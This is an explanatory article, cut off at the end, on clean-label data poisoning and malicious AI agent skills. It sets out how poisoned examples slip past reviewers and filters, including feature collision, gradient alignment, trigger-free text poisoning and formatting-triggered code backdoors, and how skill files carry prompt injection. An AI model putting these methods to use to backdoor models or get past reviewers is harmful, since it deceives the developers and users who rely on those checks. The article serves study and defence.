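# Clean-label data poisoning in AI training data and agent skills, and what human review and provenance checks can catch

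## Poisoned data, poisoned skills and what a reviewer sees

Data poisoning means altering a model's training data to change how the model behaves. In clean-label poisoning, which researchers named in 2018, every example the attacker alters still has the label or answer that a careful person would give it. A reviewer who checks the data item by item therefore finds no wrong labels or answers.

A similar problem has come up since late 2025 with skills. A skill is an installable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads to learn a task. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by running commands and using tools. A skill can read as competent and harmless but still do damage when an agent uses it. Developers and users rely on human reviewers, automated filters and provenance to guard against both problems. Provenance is the record of where data or software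 came from, who made it and how it has changed.

### Labels, and where training data comes from

Much of the research on poisoning concerns supervised learning. A developer collects examples, such as photographs, and labels each one with the right answer, like "dog" or "fish". A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the "loss", a measure of how far the model's answers are from the labels. The model learns its rule for recognizing a dog from the examples instead of being given one, so whoever supplies examples has some influence over that rule.

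Language models go through more stages. In the typical pipeline that the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes, the model first learns to predict the next word fragment in a huge quantity of raw, unlabelled internet text. The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, in this case prompts with ideal answers. After that, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their preferences to train the model again. Outsiders can supply data at each of these stages.

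The web is the largest source and the hardest to check. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text a stranger could get into a training set by commenting on other people's web pages. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped web pages, and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid touching live sites, they replaced the real comments in saved copies with planted text, then ran those copies through the tools behind an existing open training corpus. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that still had one, 5.5% survived the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13% of all pages. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in that corpus. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that 250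 poisoned documents were enough for an attack. To get that many into the final set, an attacker would have to try somewhat under 200,000 pages, which automated posting can manage. The filters gave little protection, since pages with ordinary comments survived them at a similar rate (7.2%).

Developers also buy data. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) lists the main arrangements: licences, such as Google's $60-million-a-year deal for Reddit users' posts; annotation platforms such as Scale AI, whose crowd workers label material; new work commissioned from experts through firms such as Mercor; and free public collections. The paper also points out that buyers cannot judge a dataset without examining it, and that once they have examined it they can keep a copy. Sellers therefore have a reason to restrict the inspection that might reveal a poisoned example.

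Developers also reuse one another's datasets, many of which are now written or filtered by other models. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, built an agent that traces these dependencies through public documents. For four openly documented language models, it found 1,060 dependencies, in chains of up to eight steps. In several cases, the original developers had not known of the link. The count is a lower bound because the agent could find only publicly documented dependencies.

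### Three ways to poison a picture of a dog

A training example might consist of a photograph of a dog and the label "dog". *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) sorts poisoning attacks by which of these the attacker changes.

The attacker can leave a photograph of a dog unchanged and change its label to "cat". Many flipped labels make the model less accurate overall, but a few well-chosen ones are enough to make it misclassify a particular dog.

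The attacker can leave the label alone and change the photograph's pixels by amounts that a person does not notice. A reviewer sees a dog correctly labelled "dog".

The attacker can also change both the image and its label, for instance by pasting a small patch into the corner of a dog photograph and relabelling it "cat". Gu and colleagues did this in 2017 in an attack called BadNets, which NIST counts as the first backdoor poisoning attack. A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when the input contains a certain signal, called the trigger. A model trained on enough patched dog photographs labelled "cat" will also call other patched pictures "cat", but will handle unpatched pictures normally.

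An attacker can also create a backdoor by putting a trigger into correctly labeled pictures, which is called a clean-label backdoor. According to NIST, such attacks typically need more poisoned examples than attacks with false labels, but they are more realistic because the attacker needs to control less.

Reviewers catch poisoned examples more easily when the label has been changed. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that such an example is obviously wrong on close inspection. Zeng and colleagues asked people to pick out clean images. The inspectors did well when labels had been changed, though they still missed many of those examples, and did about as well as chance when only the picture had changed.

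### What "clean-label" means

In clean-label poisoning, an attacker changes the input of a training example but keeps its correct label, so a clean example (x, y) becomes (x′, y). An attack that changes the label to a different y′ is called "dirty-label".

The term "clean-label" comes from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Most earlier work on poisoning attacks assumed that the attacker could choose the labels. According to the paper, that assumption leaves out the common situation in which human reviewers label each example as it appears to them. A clean-label attacker needs no access to the labelling process. They can leave a doctored image on the web for a scraper to collect or, to poison a spam filter, email people inside the organisation that trains it. The attack depends on the reviewer giving the example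 its correct label, so ordinary review, in which someone looks at the item and confirms the label, completes the attack.

NIST defines clean-label attacks slightly differently, by who controls the labels. In its definition, the attacker controls only the examples. NIST illustrates this with malware classification, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform and antivirus software labels it. A dishonest annotator who could falsify labels but deliberately leaves them all correct fits the 2018 definition from Shafahi and colleagues but not NIST's. The 2018 definition is more useful for judging what a reviewer can catch, because that depends more on how the finished example looks than on who labeled it.

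Text for fine-tuning usually has no label, only a prompt and an answer, so the equivalent of a correct label is an answer that is both correct and suitable for its prompt. An experiment in *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) shows why the answer must also be suitable. The researchers added a trigger word to harmful requests and paired each request with the one-word answer "Sure". The answers contained nothing harmful, yet some of the resulting models complied with new harmful requests that contained the trigger. Tan and colleagues call this "benign-label" poisoning and distinguish it from clean-label poisoning, in which the original answer stays in place. A filter that screens answers for harmful content will pass "Sure", but a person who also reads the prompt can see that the suitable answer was a refusal.

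The term "clean-label" applies only loosely to the raw web text used in the first stage of training, because that text has no labels or answers. A reviewer looking at a planted comment can do little more than judge whether an ordinary person might have posted it.

### What a skill contains and who publishes it

A skill is a folder whose only required file is SKILL.md, a text file that begins with a name and a description, followed by instructions. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the public definition of the format, limits the description to 1,024 characters but places no restrictions on the form of the instructions. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

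Agents load this material in stages. At startup, an agent reads only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. When a task seems to match a description, the agent reads all of SKILL.md, and it opens the other files only when the task requires them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) gives the example of a skill for PDF documents. Its SKILL.md points to a separate file on filling in forms, which the company's model Claude opens only when there is a form to fill in. The skill also includes a script that Claude can run, without reading it, to list a document's form fields. Loading in stages reduces how much text the model has to read, but it also means that a user who has read only the description has seen very little of the package, and that the agent may run code that neither of them has read.

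Both the code and the prose in a skill can do harm. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, stress that skills run on the user's own machine with the user's permissions, so a script can generally open any file the user can. The prose goes into the model's input, and language models have no separate channels for instructions and data. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text the model will read so that the model follows them. Skills suit this attack unusually well because an agent loads a skill in order to follow it. Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit any others thoroughly, starting with every file in the folder.

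Anyone can write a skill, and most people find skills through a registry, a public site that lists them for installation. In January 2026 Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two registries, skills.rest and SkillsMP, and 157 of the skills turned out to be malicious. These registries mainly list skills found in public code repositories and do not vet them. ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, hosts the packages itself. According to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, a listing shows the owner, versions, files, download and star counts, and security scan results. OpenClaw's *Publishing* adds that a new release cannot be found in search or installed until that exact package has passed automated checks, and it bars publishers from tagging their own work "audited" or "trusted". What users can see varies a good deal between sites. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found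 security checks on ClawHub, scores for qualities such as practicality and clarity on SkillHub, and no evaluation data on SkillsMP.

Most publishers are small. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) sampled 6,309 listings and traced them to 2,392 publishers, who averaged 4.1 listings each on SkillsMP and 1.7 on ClawHub. The sample deliberately excluded the most popular skills, so it describes the middle of the market.

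There is little public evidence that users inspect the skills they install. ClawHub grew from 33,399 to 65,175 listings in 91 days of 2026, and Xiong and Zhang (2026) found in *After the Party* that 77.86% of the listings had neither a star nor a comment. They point out that even a star does not show that anyone inspected the files. Of the skills they could read, 85.06% matched at least one of their patterns for privileged actions, such as running commands or using passwords. Those patterns are broad enough that a web address can match, so the figure measures how many skills deserve a look, not how many are dangerous.

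### How far the comparison goes

"Clean-label" is a training-data term. It applies to skills only by analogy, because a skill has no label and installing one doesn't train a model.

Poisoned training data and poisoned agent skills can fairly be compared because both look valid to someone who inspects them and cause harm later, when the trained model receives the input the attacker had in mind or the agent carries out the skill's instructions. Both also usually come from strangers and sit among far more items than anyone will read.

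The comparison breaks down over testing. Liu and colleagues took 4,287 suspicious skills and ran each in a sandbox, an isolated machine on which a skill is run and its behaviour recorded. They planted fake passwords and keys there and logged network connections and file access. In 762 cases something happened that called for a closer look by a person. Nobody can do this with a single training example, because an example does nothing by itself. Its effect exists only in a model that has trained on it together with everything else, and testing that model tests the whole dataset at once. (A sandbox has limits of its own. Each run in this study lasted at most 60 seconds, and a skill can behave differently on another day.)

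Even a reviewer with unlimited time would find nothing wrong with the label on a clean-label example, because the label is correct. A malicious skill normally contains the harmful instruction or code somewhere in its files, or a pointer to where it comes from, so there is something for the reviewer to find, even if it is well hidden. A user can also delete a malicious skill, although this does not undo the theft of any passwords. Removing the effect of poisoned web text may require retraining the model from scratch, as Graf and colleagues note.

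### Measuring a check

Suppose that a check, human or automated, goes through 1,000 items, of which 20 are poisoned. The counts below are invented.

| | Flagged | Passed as clean | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Clean | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

Recall, which Xiong and Zhang, like many security researchers, call sensitivity, is the share of poisoned items that the check flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false negative rate is the share of poisoned items that pass as clean, here 5 of 20, or 25%. Recall and the false negative rate always add up to 100%. The false positive rate is the share of clean items that the check flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are poisoned, here 15 of 64, or about 23%. The same definitions apply to skills, with "malicious" in place of "poisoned".

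Precision depends heavily on how rare the poison is. This check wrongly flags only one clean item in twenty, but three out of four of its alarms are false because there are so many clean items. If one item in 1,000 were poisoned, the same check's precision would fall to about 1.5%, and someone would have to work through all the false alarms.

Zeng and colleagues calculate precision for the items that passed instead, because many defences need a small reference set that is certain to be clean. In the table, 931 of the 936 passed items are clean, or 99.5%. That is less impressive given that 98% of all the items were clean before any checks, and it may not be clean enough for the defence. In one of their tests, a detector's catch rate for poisoned images fell from 99.95% to 3.11% after a single poisoned image got into its reference set of 100.

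The attack success rate is a separate measure, the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted. A check with good recall may not lower it. In the table, the check caught fifteen poisoned items but missed five, and if the attacker needs only five, the attack can still succeed just as often.

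## How a correctly labelled image can mislead a classifier

The lower layers of an image classifier turn a photograph into a list of numbers, called features, which represent things such as fur or fins. The last layer separates these features with a boundary, for example with dogs on one side and fish on the other. Two photographs that look nothing alike to a person can have almost the same features, and clean-label attacks on images exploit this.

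Some attackers want the trained model to misclassify one specific picture, such as the scan of one suitcase, without altering that picture. Others plant a backdoor, which makes the model give the answer they chose for any picture containing a trigger. Attacks on a single picture are easier to explain, and several backdoor methods build on them.

### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues described the basic method in 2018. The attacker picks a target image t, which the model should get wrong, and a base image b from the class that the model should name instead. Suppose that t is a fish and b is a dog. The attacker then searches for a new image x that minimises

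‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) stands for the features that the network computes from x just before its last layer. The first term is small when x has nearly the same features as the fish. The second term, weighted by β, is small when x looks like the original dog photograph. The image x then enters the training set with its correct label, "dog".

An invented case with two pixels shows how both terms can be small at once. Let an image be a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), and let the network compute a single feature, f(x) = x₁ + 10x₂. The base image b = (5, 0) has the feature 5 and the target t = (0, 1) has the feature 10. With β = 1, the attacker minimises

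(x₁ + 10x₂ − 10)² + (x₁ − 5)² + x₂²

Let the remaining gap between the poisoned image's feature and the target's be r, so r = 10 − x₁ − 10x₂. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives x₁ = 5 + r and x₂ = 10r. Substituting these into the definition of r gives r = 5 − 101r, so r is 5/102, or about 0.05, and the solution is about (5.05, 0.49).

The image has moved only 0.49, while b and t are 5.1 apart, but its feature has gone from 5 to 9.95, close to the target's 10. Almost all of the movement is in the second pixel because the feature is ten times as sensitive to that pixel as to the first. A larger β makes the change harder to see but leaves the image's feature further from the target's. With β = 100, the image would move only 0.25, and its feature would reach only about 7.5.

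A model that had never trained on x would call it a fish, because it has a fish's features. But its label is "dog", so training shifts the boundary until x falls on the dog side. The last layer works only with features, and t has nearly the same features as x, so a boundary that moves past x will probably move past t as well. Since t is not in the training set, misclassifying it adds nothing to the loss, and training does not correct the error. With a single feature, the model would also misclassify every other fish below 9.95, and the developer would notice. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features, so the boundary can tilt to put x and t on the dog side while nearly all the other fish stay on the fish side.

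Shafahi and colleagues first tried this on a network that could already recognise objects, retraining only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. They used 900 training images of each and attacked 1,099 test images one at a time, adding a single poisoned image to the training set for each attack. Every attack worked. The retrained models gave the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%, yet their overall accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average. The perfect success rate is partly due to the set-up, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 images to fit, so it could always fit the poisoned one. The researchers warn against expecting a 100% success rate in general.

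A single poisoned image failed to mislead the classifier when the whole network was retrained. The test used a small network and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 tiny training photographs in ten classes, and the goal was to get an airplane classified as a frog. The poisoned frog initially had the airplane's features, but retraining changed the lower layers until it had frog features again. The airplane kept its own features, and the boundary between the two classes hardly moved.

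The attack worked better with more poisoned images. Shafahi and colleagues made 50 from different base images and blended a copy of the target into each at 30% opacity. The network could no longer separate the target from all of them, and the target's features shifted to the wrong class. The attack succeeded in about 60% of trials that tried to get a bird classified as a dog. In trials with airplanes and frogs, it worked on 53% of randomly chosen airplanes and 70% of the airplanes the network had been least sure about.

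The faint copy means that these images are only loosely "clean-label". According to the paper, the copy is hard to notice in such small pictures if the reviewer does not know the target and does not see all the poisoned images side by side. The poisoned frog images in the airplane attack were visibly more distorted than the poisoned dog images in the bird attack.

### Gradient alignment

Feature collision depends on the network's features staying fixed, but training the whole network changes them. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) instead targeted the gradients used in training. At each step, the training algorithm computes a gradient, the direction in which changing the network's weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. Adding the target image with a false label would move the weights towards the mistake the attacker wants, but a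 reviewer would see the false label. The attack therefore makes small changes to correctly labelled images so that, together, they move the weights in the same direction as the mislabelled target would.

Let g_target be the gradient of the loss on the target image with the attacker's wrong label. Let g_poison be the sum of the gradients on the altered images with their true labels. The attacker chooses the alterations to minimise

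1 − (g_target · g_poison) / (‖g_target‖ ‖g_poison‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed, so the whole expression is 0 when they align perfectly. The lengths of the gradients cancel out, which is useful because they vary enormously during training. A separate limit keeps every pixel within a few steps of its original value on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

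To make a classifier label an otter as a Labrador, the attacker alters real photographs of Labradors, which are still correctly labelled "Labrador". The alterations are chosen so that the gradient these photographs produce in training matches the gradient the otter would produce if it were labelled "Labrador". Feature collision is a special case of this gradient matching. If a poisoned dog image has exactly the same features as a fish, labelling it "dog" produces the same gradient in the last layer as labelling the fish "dog". Geiping and colleagues match the gradient for all the layers, so the attack can survive changes in the lower ones.

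The attacker can check the alignment only on an already trained network, but the victim's network will pass through many other sets of weights during training. Geiping and colleagues proved that if the gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough, each step the victim takes also lowers the attacker's loss. They could not prove that the gradients stay aligned, but they measured the alignment. When they trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, on poisoned data, the average cosine similarity between the gradients stayed positive to the end, whereas it turned negative on clean data.

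The attack worked on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. With 0.05% of the training images altered, and no pixel changed by more than 8, newly trained ResNet-18 networks misclassified the target 80% of the time. Preparing the images took under four hours on a graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days for an earlier method that simulated training steps. The altered images had features typical of their own class, so filters that look for outliers did little better than guessing.

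### Backdoors with correct labels

Both methods require the attacker to choose one target picture in advance. A backdoor is more useful to an attacker because it works on pictures that do not exist yet. But the original BadNets attack needed false labels, and in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Turner, Tsipras and Mądry showed that these labels make the attack easy to detect. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then used it to rank the images in a training set by how likely their labels were. The set contained 100 poisoned images, and more than 20 of them were among the 300 with the least likely labels. These were plainly mislabelled.

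Keeping the true labels solved that problem but made the attack much less effective. When Turner and colleagues put the trigger on a quarter of the images in one class and left the labels alone, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. A picture of an airplane with a small mark in the corner is still easy to recognise as an airplane, so the model can learn to classify it without relying on the mark.

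Turner and colleagues therefore made the airplane harder to learn by altering each picture before adding the trigger. They tested two methods: using an image generator to blend the picture slightly towards another class, and adversarial perturbation, small pixel changes chosen to make a trained network misread the picture. Because the alterations weakened the usual cues, the trigger became the most dependable sign of an airplane, and the model relied on it. Both methods beat the plain trigger, and adversarial perturbation did better. The researchers explain that blending only fades the true content, whereas perturbation adds evidence for a different class. A model that has learned to follow the trigger against contrary evidence will also follow it on a clear photograph of a cat.

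Larger changes to the images made the attack stronger but the labels less believable. Turner and colleagues accepted that a filter might flag their images as unusual, but they wanted anyone who then checked a flagged image to see a poor picture with a correct label. Ordinary datasets contain many such pictures.

The method still needed a fair number of poisoned images, as well as pictures from the other classes. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) removed both requirements by choosing the trigger to suit the class. Earlier attackers picked an arbitrary mark and forced the model to associate it with a class such as bullfrogs. *Narcissus* instead computed a faint pattern that, when added to pictures of bullfrogs, increased a stand-in model's confidence that they were bullfrogs. The pattern is in effect a strong bullfrog cue that people do not recognise as one. The attacker needs only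 some bullfrog pictures and a general collection of other photographs, which need not include any of the victim's classes.

In a test on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, altering 50 images (0.05%) made the classifier label 85.81% of test pictures from other classes "bullfrog" when they carried the trigger. The best earlier clean-label attack that worked on pictures from any class achieved 1.72%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changed, at 64.65% compared with 64.82% without the attack. The 0.05% figure makes the attack look a little more efficient than it was, though, because those 50 images were a tenth of all the bullfrogs in the training set.

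On CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues also measured how much correct labels weaken an attack. With 25 poisoned images, the BadNets trigger succeeded 88.12% of the time with false labels and 2.60% with correct ones. *Narcissus* reached 97.36% with correct labels. These figures come from tests in which the trigger changed each pixel by at most 16 in the training images, but the researchers tripled its strength in the test images, reasoning that people check incoming images less carefully than training data. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) reports that every method tested there for identifying the class under attack failed against *Narcissus*.

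### Physical objects as triggers

Someone standing in front of a camera can't add a pattern to the digital file, so Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) tested ordinary objects as triggers in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*. They photographed ten volunteers with and without seven accessories, such as sunglasses and a fake beard, and trained a face recognition model on the photographs. The attacker wanted one volunteer to pass as another by putting on an accessory.

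Dao and colleagues used gradient alignment to alter photographs of the person to be impersonated, so that training on them had the effect of training on photographs of the impostor in sunglasses, labelled with the impersonated person's name. The poisoned images did not include the sunglasses, so a reviewer who looked for sunglasses in the training data would find none that the attacker had added.

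With 5% of the victim's photographs altered, and pixel changes of up to 16, the sunglasses worked in 85% to 99% of test pictures, depending on the pair of people. Changes that large were clearly visible in places. Halving the limit to 8 cut success to below 23% for four of the five pairs. Success stayed at 97% for the fifth, perhaps because that victim already wore glasses in some of the training photographs. For another pair, smoothing the pixel changes raised success from 52% to 98% with the limit still at 8.

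The attack worked much less often on animals than on faces. A tennis ball next to a cat was meant to make the classifier label the cat as one of five other animals. This worked in 5% to 13% of pictures when 5% of the images were altered, and in 10% to 36% when 10% were altered. Dao and colleagues suggest that this is because sunglasses hide the eyes, which face recognition depends on, while a tennis ball leaves the whole cat in view.

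The main weakness of physical triggers is that people can set them off by accident. The model mistook other volunteers for the victim in 12.5% of pictures when they wore the fake beard and 13.9% when they wore sunglasses. The impostor could also set off the beard backdoor with similar-looking objects in about half of the pictures. A change to the attack cut the error rates for other volunteers to 3.9% with the beard and 2.5% with sunglasses, but similar-looking objects still worked almost as often. In an office that used such a system, the model would eventually identify a bearded visitor as the chief executive, and someone might report the mistake. The operator could then discover the attack even if reviewers had found nothing wrong with the training data.

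### Where the attacks break

Most of these results assume that the attacker knows a lot about how the victim will train the classifier. Geiping and colleagues tested several of these assumptions in 2020.

Developers usually crop, shift and flip images at random during training, which is called data augmentation. On CIFAR-10, this cut the success rate of the gradient alignment attack from 100% to 32.5%. But when the attacker applied similar random changes while preparing the poisoned images, the success rate recovered to 91.25%. Augmentation mainly hinders attackers who haven't planned for it, and a competent attacker will plan for it because nearly everyone who trains image models uses it.

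Training from random starting weights is a more serious obstacle for feature collision. In the same framework, with 1% of the data poisoned, feature collision worked 1.25% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, compared with 90% for gradient alignment. Feature collision worked 52.5% of the time against a shallower six-layer network, although that test allowed larger pixel changes.

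The attacker may also guess wrong about which network the victim will use. The next table gives success rates for gradient alignment on a common benchmark, where the attacker could alter at most 1% of the images and change each pixel by at most 8.

| Network that the victim trains | Poison prepared on one type of network (ResNet-18) | Poison prepared on all three types |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 45% | 49% |
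| MobileNet-V2 | 36% | 38% |
| VGG11 | 8% | 35% |

Preparing the images on several types of network made up for most of the loss, but in this test those types always included the victim's. Geiping and colleagues also tried the attack on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose models they could not inspect. Using larger pixel changes, they got the wrong label into the model's top five predictions in all five runs, but it was the top prediction only once.

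Some pictures are much harder to attack than others, even for an attacker who knows everything. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran gradient alignment against 100 airplane pictures from CIFAR-10, trying each of the nine wrong labels. The average success rate was 78.94%. The attack worked every time in 58.67% of cases and in fewer than four trials out of ten in 17.44%.

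Xu and colleagues could partly predict which pictures would be hard to attack by recording how consistently clean models classified each one correctly throughout training. The attack worked 47.28% of the time for the airplanes that the models got right most consistently, and 93.83% for the least consistent. The higher figure overstates the attack's effect, because models trained without any poison often get such pictures wrong too. On a different network, VGG-13, the attack worked against the most consistently classified airplanes only about 9% of the time for one wrong label and 22% for another. An attacker who needs one specific picture misread, such as that of a particular suitcase, can't choose an easier one. Published averages over random pictures probably overstate the danger in that case.

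### Tests on newer models

Two studies from 2026 repeated the older backdoor attacks under stricter or more modern conditions, and the older attacks mostly failed. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, gave each attack the same small number of images and the same limit on pixel changes, and did not strengthen the trigger at test time. They also introduced an attack of their own. These are the success rates on ResNet-18:

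| Dataset | Images altered | Turner and colleagues' attack | *Narcissus* | *Checkerboard* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 of 50,000 | 0.57% | 0.53% | 95.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 of 50,000 | 0.15% | 11.42% | 96.39% |
| CelebA (faces) | 20 of 162,770 | 6.11% | 8.29% | 100% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 520 of 129,395 | 0.13% | 10.25% | 83.76% |

The result for *Narcissus* on CIFAR-10 differs greatly from the 97.36% that Zeng and colleagues reported for a similar number of images, most likely because the triggers differed in strength. Zeng and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 per pixel in training and 48 in testing, whereas Yang and colleagues allowed up to 10 in both. A backdoor's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the strength of its trigger.

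The new attack is also simpler. Neighbouring pixels in natural photographs tend to be similar, so Yang and colleagues calculated which faint pattern stands out most against that background. The calculation needs no training data or stand-in model, so the attacker no longer has to guess what network the victim uses. On CIFAR-10, the attack had a success rate of 74.41% with a single poisoned image.

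Newer network designs protected against the attack in some tests but not others. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, have largely replaced older convolutional networks such as ResNet. When Yang and colleagues trained a small vision transformer from scratch on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 35.77% of the time with 20 poisoned images and 53.58% with 100. They suspect that the dataset was too small for the transformer to learn either the task or the trigger well. When they fine-tuned larger networks pretrained on ImageNet, the attack succeeded 79.21% of the time on Swin-T, a transformer, and 84.51% on ConvNeXt-S, a recent convolutional design. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) reports success rates over 99% on convolutional networks with correct labels, and over 99% on leading transformers when the attacker knew the model.

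In the ImageNet results, the 520 altered images made up only 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the class under attack. With 460 altered images, the success rate dropped from 83.76% to 59.23%. An attacker might well control that much of a class in a face recognition system where users upload their own pictures, but doing so would be difficult for photographs of a common animal scraped from thousands of websites.

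*CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studied vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures or describe them in words. The researchers fine-tuned four openly available models, including LLaVA-v1.5 and Qwen-2.5-VL, with 5% of the images poisoned and every caption left correct. The attacker wanted the models to write "dog" instead of "people" whenever the trigger was present. Five older clean-label attacks, including *Narcissus*, succeeded between 5% and 15% of the time. Guo and colleagues think that these attacks carry over enough information to confuse two classes but not enough to change a description.

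One clean-label attack uses an image generator to redraw the most important part of each picture, guided by a picture that contains the trigger, instead of adding faint noise everywhere. The attacker prepares the images with a public model and needs no access to the victim's. The attack succeeded 84% to 88% of the time. The best attacks with false captions reached up to 95%, which fits the observation in *HalluProbe* (2026) that clean-label backdoors are generally weaker but stealthier. With 2% of the images poisoned, success on LLaVA-v1.5 was about 60%.

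Guo and colleagues aimed for partly redrawn pictures that look natural, not for exact copies of the originals. The poisoned images differ a good deal from the originals, scoring 0.71 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, and a reviewer who had the original could see the difference at once. But someone checking a newly downloaded dataset normally has only the altered picture and a caption that describes it correctly.

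## Training text that reads as normal and still changes a language model

An attacker can change every pixel in a photograph too slightly for anyone to see, but any change to a sentence changes its visible words. Attackers who poison text therefore hide their work in other ways. Some leave the trigger out of the poisoned examples, so searching for the trigger won't find them. Others choose a trigger that looks like ordinary formatting, or spread a faint signal over thousands of examples, none of which looks wrong even to someone who knows about the attack.

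### Poisoned examples without the trigger

Suppose a company trains a classifier to sort film reviews into positive and negative. An attacker who wants good ratings for a James Bond film could add negative reviews of it labelled "positive", so that "James Bond" becomes a trigger for the positive label. But if the company noticed that even scathing Bond reviews were classified as positive, it could search the training data for that name and immediately find the poisoned examples.

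Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, found a way to remove the title and keep much of the effect. They started with reviews of this kind and replaced one word fragment at a time until nothing of the title was left. To choose each replacement, they estimated what a single training step on the altered review would do to the model:

θ′ = θ − η∇L_train(θ)

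Here θ is the model's weights, L_train is the loss on the training data, including the altered review, and η is the step size. The attacker wants the new weights θ′ to give a low loss on a separate set of negative Bond reviews labelled "positive". Gradient alignment does much the same for images, where training on altered images of Labradors has the effect of training on a mislabelled image of an otter. An attacker would not know the victim's weights, so Wallace and colleagues averaged their estimates over several models.

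They added 50 such examples to a training set of 67,439. The trained classifier labeled 49% of negative reviews containing the film's title as positive. Leaving the title in the poisoned examples raised that rate to 100% but made the examples easy to find. Accuracy on other reviews fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points. The method also worked on other tasks, though less well. With 150 poisoned examples, nearly 20% of the sentences a language model wrote about the iPhone were negative, and a translation model turned "iced coffee" into "hot coffee" more than 40% of the time.

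Even an inspector who knew the trigger would have had a lot to read. When Wallace and colleagues ranked the 6,970 training sentences by their similarity to reviews containing the trigger title, they had to read 1,555 to find 42 of the 50 poisoned ones. But the poisoned examples were poorly disguised. Many were not fluent English, and they were not clean-label, because they combined negative wording with a positive label.

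Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025), in *SteganoBackdoor*, dealt with the fluency problem. They also began with sentences that contained the trigger and replaced one fragment at a time, but gave each candidate sentence a score with three parts:

L = L_payload + λ₁L_fluency + λ₂L_overlap

The payload term measures how far one training step on the sentence moves a stand-in model towards the attacker's answer on other sentences containing the trigger. The fluency term penalises sentences that the stand-in model rates as improbable English. The overlap term penalises words that the model represents in much the same way as the trigger. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ stay close to zero until a sentence crosses a set limit, so the search spends most of its effort keeping the payload strong. By the end of the search, the effect depends on the whole sentence rather than on one or two suspicious words.

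In one test, the trigger was again James Bond, and the model was RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. With 50 poisoned examples among 67,349 clean ones, Xue and colleagues' attack succeeded 93.5% of the time, compared with 73.2% for Wallace and colleagues' method from the same starting sentences. Xue and colleagues then ran automated filters over the data, removed every poisoned example that any filter flagged, and retrained the model on the rest. Their attack still succeeded 88.1% of the time, because 37 of its 50 examples had survived, while the older attack's success rate fell to 15.6%. They found that their attack also worked on larger models, with up to 14 billion parameters.

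The attack depends on knowing the victim model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into fragments. Examples built for RoBERTa's tokenizer worked only 5.5% of the time on BERT, a similar model with a different tokenizer. A clean model makes the same mistake about as often. Public documentation often names a model's tokenizer, but an attacker who posts poisoned text online for anyone to collect can't fit it to every tokenizer at once.

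The examples are still not strictly clean-label. Xue and colleagues started with sentences that plainly contradicted their labels, such as an obviously negative sentence labelled "positive", and nothing in the method corrects the mismatch. A reviewer who reads the sentence and its label together may well notice it. (In a small audit that hid the labels, two of six readers picked out the poisoned sentence anyway.)

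### Code formatting as a trigger

A backdoor is of little use if the victim never types the trigger. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) solved this for code-completion models by using the layout of the code, such as its spacing and line breaks, as the trigger. Many programmers run a formatter, a program that tidies the layout automatically, and 68% of the most popular Python projects the researchers examined require contributors to follow a set style. A programmer who uses the formatter Yapf would therefore supply the trigger without knowing it.

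In this scenario, the attacker fine-tunes an openly available model and publishes it as a secure coding assistant. Tran and colleagues first trained a model on more than 100,000 real scripts to tell apart five formatting styles. They then trained it on matched examples in which scripts in the trigger style came with a function that had a security flaw, and other scripts came with a secure one. Formatting was the only reliable difference between the two groups, so the model learned to rely on it.

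The next table shows how often a 32-billion-parameter model wrote vulnerable code after the researchers poisoned it to leave out proper checks on user input.

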